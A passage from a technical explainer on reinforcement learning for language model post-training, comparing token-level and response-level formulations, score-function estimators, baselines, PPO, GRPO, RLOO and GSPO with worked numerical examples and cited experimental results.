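| Reward | $r(x,y)$ | 0 until the last token, then $r(x,y)$ |
| Steps per episode | 1 | Number of tokens |

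The token-level transitions are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that the transitions are also known in advance, but that this MDP lacks a reward function, which has to come from data. A reward model provides that function.

We can write the three responses in the running example as pairs of tokens. Let A be "Hello there", B "Good evening" and C "Good morning", ignoring the token that marks the end. The policy starts with "Hello" or "Good", each with probability 0.5. After "Hello" it always writes "there". After "Good" it writes "evening" with probability 0.6 and "morning" with probability 0.4. The probability of C is then $0.5\times0.4=0.2$, and A and B keep their probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. The rewards are still 1, 0 and 2.

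### Why both mappings give the same gradient

Write $s_t$ for the prompt plus the tokens before token $t$. The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t).$$

Substituting this into the gradient of expected reward from the previous section gives

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

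For an MDP with many steps, Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, derives a formula that weights each action by $G_t$, the return from that action onwards:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

With a single reward at the end and no discounting, $G_t=r(x,y)$ for every token, so the two expressions are equal for each sampled response, not just on average.

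Suppose the policy samples "Good morning". Its log-probability is $\log0.2=-1.61$, the sum of $-0.69$ for "Good" and $-0.92$ for "morning". Raising the logit of "Good" increases the first term at a rate of $1-0.5=0.5$, and raising the logit of "morning" increases the second at a rate of $1-0.4=0.6$. With a reward of 2, this sample contributes 1.0 to the gradient for "Good" and 1.2 to the gradient for "morning". The response-level calculation gives the same numbers. For example, raising the logit of "Good" by a small $h$ changes the response's probability from 0.2 to about $0.2+0.1h$, a relative increase of $0.5h$.

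Discounting breaks the equality, because at $\gamma=0.99$ a reward that arrives 100 tokens later counts for 37% of its value. Yang and colleagues point out that discounting therefore favours short responses, and that nearly all training frameworks for language models set $\gamma=1$.

When rewards arrive during the response, such as a KL penalty on each token, the token-level formula leaves out those that came before a given token, since that token could not have influenced them. This changes the estimate from a single sample but not the average, because each omitted reward multiplies a gradient whose average is zero.

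### Credit for individual tokens

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions were responsible for a reward. The estimate above gives every token in a response the same weight, so when the policy samples "Good morning", the estimate credits "Good" as well as "morning". But "Good" is a slightly bad start, because responses that begin with it have an average reward of $0.6\times0+0.4\times2=0.8$, below the overall average of 0.9.

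The token-level MDP gives each token its own advantage. Since the transitions are deterministic, this is the value after the token minus the value before it, which is $0.8-0.9=-0.1$ for "Good" and $2-0.8=1.2$ for "morning". These add up to 1.1, the advantage of the whole response.

With these advantages as weights, every sample gives a gradient of $-0.05$ for the logit of "Good". If the weight is instead the advantage of the whole response, "Good morning" gives $0.55$, "Good evening" gives $-0.45$ and "Hello there" gives $-0.05$. The probability-weighted average of these gradients is also $-0.05$, but individual samples often give a gradient with the wrong sign.

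A real training program has to estimate these values, and PPO usually does so with a critic. Wolfe explains in *REINFORCE* that the critic is typically another copy of the language model, trained alongside the policy because the values change as the policy does. Errors in the critic can mislead training. If it estimated the value after "Good" as 1.2 instead of 0.8, the credit for "Good" would be $+0.3$, and training would favour the worse start. A safer option is to use the critic only as a baseline, subtracting its estimate at each token from the reward actually received. Errors then add noise but no bias. But "Good" in "Good morning" would again receive $2-0.9=1.1$, so this option gives up most of the finer credit.

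Another option is to obtain more rewards. Yang and colleagues describe process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning. These scores are expensive to collect from people, and every extra reward gives the policy something else to exploit.

GRPO has no critic and gives every token in a response the same advantage. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that this uniform advantage, together with states that merely list past actions, reduces the token-level MDP to a contextual bandit. In their tests on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and Countdown (an arithmetic puzzle), repeated supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct and incorrect answers performed about as well as GRPO.

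Samineni and colleagues also attribute the growth in response length during training to equal credit. GRPO divides each response's advantage by its number of tokens, so it penalises each token less in a long wrong answer than in a short one. An advantage of $-1$ becomes $-0.01$ per token in a 100-token response but only $-0.001$ in a 1,000-token one. The proof above suggests that the division by length is the real cause. Without it, equal credit gives the correct gradient of expected reward, which favours long responses only if they earn higher rewards.

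### The argument for treating the response as one action

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that RLHF does not need to model partial responses. Because the reward model scores only complete responses and transitions are deterministic, the problem reduces to a bandit. A critic is meant to reduce variance, but it introduces bias. The team expects variance to be modest in RLHF because training starts from a capable language model that puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step. If so, reducing variance further is not worth the bias.

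They tested this by varying $\lambda$, a PPO setting that controls how much the advantage estimates rely on the critic. Reward was highest at $\lambda=1$, where the critic serves only as a baseline, and fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased. They also found that clipping, PPO's safeguard against large policy changes, was active less than 5% of the time, and that removing it did no harm.

Their main comparison used Pythia-6.9B for summaries and dialogue, and Llama-7B for dialogue. GPT-4 compared each model's outputs with reference responses from the data sets, giving the percentage win rates below.

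| Method | Action | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Token | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | Response | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, four samples | Response | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several responses to each prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each one.

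The large gap between PPO and RLOO has several possible causes besides the choice of action. RLOO had four responses per prompt to learn from, and PPO's estimates depended more on a critic. PPO's dialogue responses with Llama also averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 47.2 for REINFORCE, so that run may have gone badly.

Vanilla policy gradient and REINFORCE are the closest match, and their results differ by 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 percentage points. Their baselines also differ, since vanilla policy gradient uses a learned critic and REINFORCE uses a moving average of past rewards. In theory the two have the same expected gradient, so I expect the mapping itself to make little difference. The results are better evidence that a critic is unnecessary for short responses with one final reward. Ahmadian and colleagues did not test tasks with intermediate rewards.

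### Probability ratios per token or per response

The equivalence proof assumes that the policy being trained also generated the responses. In practice, developers often take several gradient steps on one batch, so the policy drifts from the one that generated the batch. They correct for this by weighting each sample by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one. PPO and GRPO clip this ratio, which removes the incentive to push it further from 1 once it leaves a set range.

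Whether the action is a token or the whole response now matters, because a response's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each of 500 tokens becomes 1% more likely, each token's ratio is 1.01, but the response's ratio is about 145.

In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue for response-level ratios on the principle that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward". Their method, GSPO, uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is 1.01 in this example, and clips whole responses. GRPO clips individual tokens and weights each one by its own ratio. In experiments on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, GSPO outperformed GRPO with the same amount of computation, even though it clipped about 100 times as many tokens.

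That model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parts, called experts, for each token. About 10% of the experts in use changed after each gradient update, which made the token ratios fluctuate. GRPO needed Routing Replay, a workaround that reuses the earlier choice of experts, while GSPO trained stably without it. GSPO's ratio is not an exact correction either, since the exact ratio in the example is 145.

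The same team later gave a justification for token-level ratios. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng and colleagues write each token's ratio as $1+\delta_t$ and drop all products of the small numbers $\delta_t$:

$$\prod_t(1+\delta_t)\approx1+\sum_t\delta_t.$$

For two tokens with ratios of 1.1 and 1.2, the exact product is 1.32 and the approximation is 1.30. For the 500 tokens above, the approximation gives 6 instead of 145. The token-level gradient is therefore close to the correct gradient only while the policy stays close to the policy that generated the responses. Zheng and colleagues accept this limitation because the exact response ratio varies too much to be usable. In their experiments, a basic policy gradient with token-level ratios was the most stable method when they used each batch for only one update. When they reused batches, they needed both clipping and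 Routing Replay.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that a token's ratio is a poor measure of how far the policy has moved. A token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, outside the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, although it gained less than one percentage point, whereas a token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 loses 19 points but stays inside the range with a ratio of 0.81. The paper's method still works token by token, but instead of the ratio it limits an estimate of how much probability has moved.

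It is still unclear whether clipping works better on individual tokens or on whole responses. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports a preliminary experiment in which removing GSPO's response-level weights barely changed the learning curves, suggesting that GSPO's benefit comes from clipping whole responses. But *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) cites work on GMPO that found token-level clipping was less aggressive and kept the ratios in a tighter range. *HISPO* (2026) proposes a compromise that works with segments of a response.

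### Conversations and tool use

The one-step description stops fitting when someone or something else writes part of the text. A chatbot receives a reply from the user, and a coding agent runs a program and reads the output before deciding what to do next. If the policy writes $y_1$, the environment replies with $o$ and the policy then writes $y_2$, the probability of the exchange is

$$\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\;P(o\mid x,y_1)\;\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_1,o).$$

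The policy does not control $o$, so the whole exchange is not a single action. The problem is also no longer a bandit, because $y_1$ affects the state in which the policy chooses $y_2$.

As Lambert's derivation shows, the environment's probabilities do not depend on $\theta$, so they drop out of the gradient of the log-probability, which leaves a sum over the tokens the policy wrote. Training code has to exclude the user's messages and the tool's output from this sum, or it will also train the model to produce them.

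The environment makes credit assignment harder because it adds luck. Suppose an agent's search finds a useful page 70% of the time, and the agent answers correctly 90% of the time with a useful page and 20% of the time without one. Its overall success rate is then 69%. With a single baseline of 0.69, any correct answer earns an advantage of 0.31. With a baseline that depends on whether the page was useful, a correct answer earns 0.8 after a useless page and 0.1 after a useful one, which better reflects how well the agent did with what it had.

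*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* includes a variant for such cases that keeps one ratio per response but lets each token have its own advantage. *ACLArena* (2026) nevertheless uses ordinary GSPO to train agents on long tasks, and reports that it makes training more stable than token-level methods do.

Yang and colleagues describe agents that periodically replace the record of past turns with a summary, so the next state is not always the old text with new text added.

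## The reinforcement learning gradient: derivation, noise and remedies

REINFORCE, RLOO, PPO and GRPO all start from the score-function gradient. Its estimates are correct on average but vary widely from sample to sample. The algorithms differ mainly in how they reduce this variance, and some of their methods introduce bias.

### Deriving the estimator

For a single prompt, expected reward is a sum over all possible responses, so its gradient is

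$$\nabla_\theta J=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y).$$

The reward does not contain $\theta$, so the gradient acts only on the probabilities:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Sampling cannot estimate this sum directly, because the terms $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta$ are not probabilities and some are negative. The chain rule provides a way round this. Since $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta=\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta/\pi_\theta$, we can replace $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta$ by $\pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$:

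$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The probabilities are now the weights, so the sum is an average over responses from the policy:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Dividing by $\pi_\theta$ is safe because softmax never gives a response a probability of exactly zero. The estimator gets its name from $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which statisticians call the score. This score is unrelated to the reward model's score.

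Ronald Williams introduced REINFORCE in 1992, in *Simple statistical gradient-following algorithms for connectionist reinforcement learning*. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the name stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor X Offset Reinforcement X Characteristic Eligibility". In modern terms, the three factors on the right-hand side are the learning rate, the reward minus a baseline, and the gradient of the log-probability.

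### What the estimator requires

The estimator needs samples from the policy and a way to compute and differentiate their log-probabilities. A language model provides both. Training code multiplies the log-probability of each response by its reward, treats the reward as a constant and backpropagates through the product.

The reward enters the gradient only as a multiplier, so it need not be differentiable or even continuous. It can come from a unit test that returns 0 or 1, a person's verdict, or a reward model on someone else's server that returns only a number. The drawback is that a reward of 2 for "Good morning" does not show which change to the response would have earned more. That information comes only from sampling other responses and scoring them.

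The derivation also assumes that the reward does not depend on $\theta$ and that the responses come from the current policy. If the reward depends on $\theta$, the gradient has an extra term, $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta r]$.

### Every draw in the running example

When the policy draws response $y$, the gradient of $\log p_y$ is $1-p_y$ with respect to the logit of $y$ and $-p_i$ with respect to the logit of each other response $i$. The table lists these entries for A, B and C in order.

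| Draw | Probability | Reward | Gradient of log-probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) | (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2) | (0, 0, 0) |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | (−0.5, −0.3, 0.8) | (−1.0, −0.6, 1.6) |

The average of the estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is the exact gradient, (0.05, −0.27, 0.22). No single estimate is close to it. The policy draws A half of the time, and the estimate then lowers the logit of C, even though C is the best response.

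For C's logit, the variance is

$$0.5\times(-0.2)^2+0.3\times0^2+0.2\times1.6^2-0.22^2\approx0.48.$$

The standard deviation is 0.70, about three times the true value of 0.22. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value would take about 1,000 sampled responses, even though the problem has only three possible responses.

### Subtracting a baseline

The cheapest remedy is to replace $r$ by $r-b$, where $b$ is a baseline. If $b$ is independent of the sampled response, the average of the term it adds splits into a product:

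$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}[b]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0.$$

The second factor is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1, as shown earlier. The baseline can therefore depend on the prompt, or on other responses to the same prompt, without adding bias. It cannot depend on the response whose reward it is subtracted from. If $b=r(x,y)$, for example, every estimate would be zero.

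With the average reward of 0.9 as the baseline, the estimates for C's logit become −0.02, 0.18 and 0.88 for draws of A, B and C. Their average is still 0.22, but the variance falls from 0.48 to 0.12, so about 240 responses now give the same accuracy as 1,000 did without the baseline. A draw of B, which contributed nothing before, now lowers B's logit.

Baselines matter even more for reward models, because the zero point of their scores is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every reward raises the variance for C's logit to 22 without a baseline, but it stays at 0.12 with a baseline of 10.9. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, saw a similar effect when they trained a policy to swing up a simulated pendulum. They measured the noise scale, the variance of the gradient estimate divided by the squared length of its average. For the starting policy in episodes of five actions, the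 noise scale was about 70,000 without a baseline and 10 with GRPO's baseline.

The average reward is a good baseline but not always the best one. The variance for a given logit is lowest when $b$ is an average of the rewards weighted by the squared gradient of the log-probability. For C's logit this average is 1.73, which reduces the variance to 0.0075. The best value is 0.9 for A and 0.39 for B, so no single baseline is best for all three. Computing these weights exactly for a large network would require a separate gradient for every sample. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, approximate them from the token probabilities that the model computes anyway. They report that four responses per prompt then perform as well as 32 with ordinary group baselines, which saves over 65% of the tokens.

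### Why long responses are noisier

Suppose a response has 100 tokens, and the policy picks each token from two equally likely options. The reward is 1 if the first token is the better option and 0 otherwise, so the other 99 tokens don't affect it. Each position has its own logit, and the baseline is 0.5.

The estimate for the first position is then exactly 0.25 in every sample, which is correct. Each of the other positions gets $+0.25$ or $-0.25$ at random, although its true gradient is zero. A single sample therefore changes all 100 logits by the same magnitude, even though only the first affects the reward. The reward carries at most one bit of information and does not identify the token that determined it. Separating the first position from the others requires averaging. Over 100 samples, the estimates for the other positions shrink to about 0.025 in magnitude, while the first stays at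 0.25.

The noise scale in this example is 99, and for a response of $T$ tokens it would be $T-1$. Wei and colleagues prove a more general bound. Each token's term in the gradient of the log-probability has mean zero given the text before it, so the cross-products between terms average to zero and the expected squared lengths add. If each term's expected squared length is at most $C$ and the reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance of the estimate is at most $CT$. If every step had its own reward, the total reward could also grow with $T$, and the bound would grow as $T^3$.

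Wei and colleagues also measured the noise, since an upper bound does not prove that it has to grow. When they lengthened episodes from 5 to 200 actions, the noise scale of GRPO's estimator rose from 13 to 533 for the pendulum, which has one motor, and from 144 to 4,032 for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner with six controls. These policies are tiny networks, and the pendulum measurements come from runs with different batch sizes, so the exact rate of growth may not carry over to language models.

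### A learned value function

A critic used only as a baseline adds no bias, even if its predictions are inaccurate, because they depend only on the text before the token. However, using a critic requires training another large model and keeping it in memory alongside the policy, the reward model and the reference model.

PPO usually relies on the critic more heavily, through generalised advantage estimation (GAE). If $V_t$ is the critic's prediction just before token $t$, the change $V_{t+k}-V_t$ estimates how much the next $k$ tokens improved the response, without using the actual reward. GAE averages these changes over all $k$, with weights proportional to $\lambda^{k-1}$, and the remaining weight goes to the actual reward minus $V_t$. A smaller $\lambda$ removes more of the noise from later tokens, but errors in the critic's later predictions bias the estimate unless $\lambda=1$.

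Long responses require a careful choice of $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0.95$, the actual reward has a weight of only 0.6% in the estimate for the first of 100 tokens. Wei and colleagues set $\lambda=1-1/(\alpha T)$ for a response of length $T$, so the reward's weight at the first token of a long response is about $e^{-1/\alpha}$. This weight is 51% at $\alpha=1.5$, 14% at $\alpha=0.5$ and less than 0.01% at $\alpha=0.1$.

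A more accurate critic does not necessarily produce a better policy. In a mathematics experiment, Wei and colleagues gave one critic the reference answer and a worked solution, neither of which the policy could see. By the last token, this critic explained 97% of the variance in rewards, compared with 53% for an ordinary critic. Yet the accuracy of the resulting policies on held-out problems differed by at most 0.9 percentage points. This may be partly because the two critics were almost equally good near the start of a response.

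### The average of the other responses

With $K$ responses to a prompt, RLOO's leave-one-out baseline gives response $i$ the advantage

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j.$$

If the draws are A, C and A, with rewards 1, 2 and 1, the baselines are 1.5, 1 and 1.5 and the advantages are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. The other responses are independent of the one being judged, so the estimate is unbiased. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the method to Kool and colleagues (2019) and Ahmadian and colleagues. Its main drawback is that it needs extra responses, although training uses all of them. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the method uses less memory than PPO because it has no critic.

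Writing $u_i$ for the gradient of response $i$'s log-probability, we can rearrange the leave-one-out estimate as the average, over all pairs of responses, of

$$\tfrac12\,(r_i-r_j)(u_i-u_j).$$

Each pair moves the policy towards the response with the higher reward, in proportion to the difference between the two rewards. Estimators that average over pairs in this way are U-statistics. In *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) use the theory of U-statistics to prove that, as groups grow, the error approaches that of an ideal algorithm that knows the policy's exact value on each prompt.

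The running example shows how fast this happens. The table gives the variance for C's logit after averaging over one group.

| Group size | No baseline | Leave-one-out | Exact baseline of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.242 | 0.122 | 0.058 |
| 4 | 0.121 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 16 | 0.030 | 0.0078 | 0.0073 |

With two responses per prompt, the baseline is a single noisy reward, so the variance is twice the ideal. With 16, it is 7% above the ideal. But for a fixed total number of responses, larger groups mean fewer prompts. Zhou and colleagues derive a best group size, which depends on the training data and the model but not on the training budget.

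### GRPO's group normalisation

With $G$ responses to a prompt, GRPO subtracts $\bar r$, the average reward of the whole group, including the response it is judging. It then divides the result by $d$, which measures the spread of the group's rewards as a standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{d}.$$

Including the response in its own baseline breaks the independence condition, but this only multiplies the average gradient by $1-1/G$, which is 0.75 for a group of four. The direction is still correct, and a higher learning rate makes up for the smaller magnitude. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which omits the division, is therefore the same as leave-one-out apart from this constant factor.

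Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because it changes how much each prompt counts. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and the policy solves one prompt 50% of the time and another 1% of the time. Their standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.1, so in large groups GRPO doubles the gradient for one and multiplies the other by ten. In general, if $p$ is the probability of success, the average gradient for a prompt becomes

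$$\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big).$$

This arcsine result, which Zhou and colleagues credit to Davis and Recht (2025), implies that GRPO's gradient is a biased estimate of $\nabla_\theta J$ but is close to the correct gradient of a different objective. That objective gives more weight to prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves.

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) treats the division as a source of bias and says that removing it can speed up training. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend the division because it adjusts the step size automatically. They prove, in a simplified model with one correct answer per prompt, that expected reward has low curvature whenever the variance $p(1-p)$ is small, so larger steps are safe on those prompts.

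Their experiments kept the group-average baseline and changed only the division. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, normalisation led by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones after 300 steps, though the gap later narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, normalisation made no clear difference. It seems to help most when prompts vary in difficulty and many are still unsolved.

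These experiments used 0/1 rewards, which limit how much the division can inflate a gradient. In a group of 16 with at least one success and one failure, the standard deviation cannot fall below 0.24. Continuous rewards have no such minimum, and in one of Wei and colleagues' pendulum experiments, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the groups' standard deviations came to differ by a factor of 657. Normalisation then gave groups with almost identical rewards as much weight as groups with real differences, and the policy did worse than with Dr. GRPO. A reward model also produces continuous scores, so the same problem could arise when all responses to a prompt score nearly alike.

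GRPO also wastes responses when all of a group's rewards are equal, because every advantage is then zero, as it is with leave-one-out. For a prompt that the policy solves 1% of the time, this happens in about 85% of groups of 16.

### PPO's ratio and clipping

PPO's probability ratio and clipping deal with the reuse of old responses, not with noise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives one to four gradient steps per batch as common practice. Write $\rho=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the ratio of a whole response. For any quantity $f$,

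$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\rho f\big]=\sum_y\pi_{\text{old}}\,\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,f=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[f\big].$$

Multiplying by this ratio therefore keeps the estimate unbiased, at the price of high variance when the two policies differ a lot. PPO uses token ratios, which are only approximately correct, and clips them. It maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

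where the clip function limits $\rho$ to the given range and $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. The gradient is zero in two cases: when the advantage is positive and $\rho$ is already above $1+\varepsilon$, and when the advantage is negative and $\rho$ is already below $1-\varepsilon$. In all other cases the gradient is the same as without clipping, so a later step can still reverse a change in the wrong direction.

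Clipping adds bias, as the running example shows if we treat each response as one action. After one exact gradient step with a learning rate of 1, the ratios for A, B and C are 1.05, 0.76 and 1.24. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, clipping removes the gradients for B and C, whose ratios have moved more than 0.2 from 1. Only A still contributes a gradient, with its old advantage of 0.1. Another step on the same batch would therefore raise A's probability and slightly lower C's, even though C is the best response and A is now below average.

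Clipping adds little computation, since the program only has to store the old log-probabilities. On the first step after sampling, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect, so any bias in PPO's estimate at that point comes from the critic.

### Comparing the estimators at different batch sizes

Larger batches reduce noise but not bias, so the best estimator should depend on the batch size. Wei and colleagues tested this in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They used the same masking rule in place of clipping for both PPO and GRPO, so they compared PPO's critic with GRPO's group normalisation.

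They trained Qwen2.5-3B to solve mathematics problems and Qwen3.5-4B to carry out tasks by running commands in a terminal. The table gives average test scores in per cent. A lower $\alpha$ means more reliance on the critic.

| Task | Responses per batch | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
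| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO was better with small batches, and GRPO caught up as batches grew. In mathematics, the PPO runs that relied most on the critic fell behind once batches reached 1,024 responses, as one would expect if their remaining error were mostly bias. The mathematics scores are averages over three training runs, but each terminal score comes from a single run, so chance differences between runs could account for some of the gaps in the terminal scores.

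Wei and colleagues explain the crossover with an approximate formula for the expected cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients:

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

Here $B$ is the batch size, $\nu$ is the noise scale and $c$ is the cosine with unlimited data. Suppose a critic-based estimator has $c=0.8$ and $\nu=100$, while a critic-free one has $c=1$ and $\nu=1{,}000$. With 16 responses, their cosines are 0.30 and 0.13, so the critic helps. The cosines are equal at 1,500 responses, and with 4,096 they are 0.79 and 0.90. The formula closely matched measurements in the control tasks, but Wei and colleagues did not test this explanation of the crossover on language models.

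The critic also adds computation to each step. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 responses per batch roughly matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which all the PPO runs shared. With 2,048 responses per batch, GRPO matched PPO while using 18 to 29% less computation.

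## The reparameterised gradient, and why sampled words block it

The reparameterised gradient uses the slope of the reward, which often makes its estimates much less noisy than those of the score-function gradient. But it requires the response to change smoothly with the policy's parameters, and a sampled token doesn't. The usual remedies replace the token or its derivative with a smooth approximation, which biases the gradient.

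### Deriving the estimator

Reparameterisation separates the randomness in a response from the policy's parameters. Suppose the policy produces its response as

$$y=g(\varepsilon,\theta),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise whose distribution does not depend on $\theta$. For a single prompt, the expected reward is then an average over the noise:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[r(g(\varepsilon,\theta))\big].$$

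In the score-function derivation, $\theta$ set the probabilities of the responses. Here it sits inside the function being averaged, so the derivative can move inside the expectation. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_y r(y)\right].$$

The gradient estimate from each sample is the slope of the reward with respect to the response, multiplied by the rate at which the response changes with the policy's parameters. A program draws the noise, computes the response and its score, and backpropagates from the score through the reward model into the policy, without needing the probability of the response.

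*Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions. The distribution of the noise must not depend on $\theta$, and for almost every value of the noise, $g$ must be differentiable at every $\theta$. The size of the gradient must also have a bound with a finite average, which is the standard justification for moving a derivative inside an expectation. The reward must be differentiable in the response, which rules out unit tests as the reward.

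### A policy that outputs one number

Suppose the response $y$ is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1, and the reward is $-(y-3)^2$. The expected reward is $-(\mu-3)^2-1$, so the true gradient with respect to $\mu$ is 6 at $\mu=0$.

Because $y=\mu+\varepsilon$, raising $\mu$ moves $y$ by the same amount. The reparameterised estimate is therefore the slope of the reward, $-2(y-3)=6-2\varepsilon$, which has mean 6 and variance 4. The score-function estimate multiplies the reward by the gradient of the log-density, which is $\varepsilon$, so each sample gives $-(\varepsilon-3)^2\varepsilon$. This also has mean 6, but its variance is 222.

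| Estimator | Average | Variance | Samples for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reparameterised | 6 | 4 | 11 |
| Score-function, mean reward as baseline | 6 | 82 | 228 |
| Score-function, no baseline | 6 | 222 | 617 |

For example, if $\varepsilon=1$, the response is 1 and the reward is $-4$. The score-function estimate without a baseline is $-4$, which has the wrong sign, while the reparameterised estimate is $+4$. The best constant baseline is $-12$, close to the mean reward of $-10$, but it only lowers the variance to 78.

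The gap widens as responses get longer. Suppose the response has 100 independent numbers, each with its own mean and its own term $-(y_i-3)^2$ in the reward. The reparameterised estimate for each mean still has a variance of 4, because the reward's slope with respect to each number does not depend on the other 99. The score-function estimate has a variance of 3,844, even with the mean reward as its baseline, because it uses the total reward, which includes noise from the other 99 terms.

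In *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) describe the reparameterised gradient as typically less noisy than the score-function gradient where both apply. The exceptions are rewards with steep local bumps. If the reward is $\sin(10y)$, the true gradient at $\mu=0$ is almost exactly zero because the bumps average out, but the reparameterised estimate has a variance of 50, compared with 0.5 for the score-function estimate. A reward model whose score varied sharply between similar responses would cause the same problem.

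### A reward with a step

Now let the reward be 1 if $y$ is above 0 and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is the probability that $y$ is positive, and its derivative with respect to $\mu$ is about 0.40 at $\mu = 0$. But the reward is flat on both sides of the step, so the reparameterised estimate is 0 for every sample, however large the batch. The score-function estimate still averages about 0.40.

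Raising $\mu$ by 0.01 makes $y$ cross zero for about 0.4% of noise values, and for those the reward jumps from 0 to 1. The reward doesn't change for the other 99.6%. The average reward therefore rises by 0.004, which is a gradient of 0.40. All of the gradient comes from the jumps, and a derivative taken at a fixed noise value misses them.

Replacing the step with a smooth curve restores a usable slope. With the reward $1/(1+e^{-y/w})$ and $w=0.1$, the reparameterised estimate has an average of 0.392 and a variance of 0.5. With $w=0.01$, the average is 0.399, which is closer to the step's true gradient, but the variance rises to 6.5 because most samples land where the curve is flat and the few that land on the steep part contribute very large values.

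### Drawing a token with Gumbel noise

To reparameterise a token, we need a function that turns logits and independent noise into a draw with the right probabilities. The Gumbel-max trick provides one. For each token $i$, draw a number $U_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute $G_i=-\log(-\log U_i)$, which has a Gumbel distribution. Then add this noise to the logit $z_i$ and pick the token with the largest total:

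$$y=\arg\max_i\,(z_i+G_i).$$

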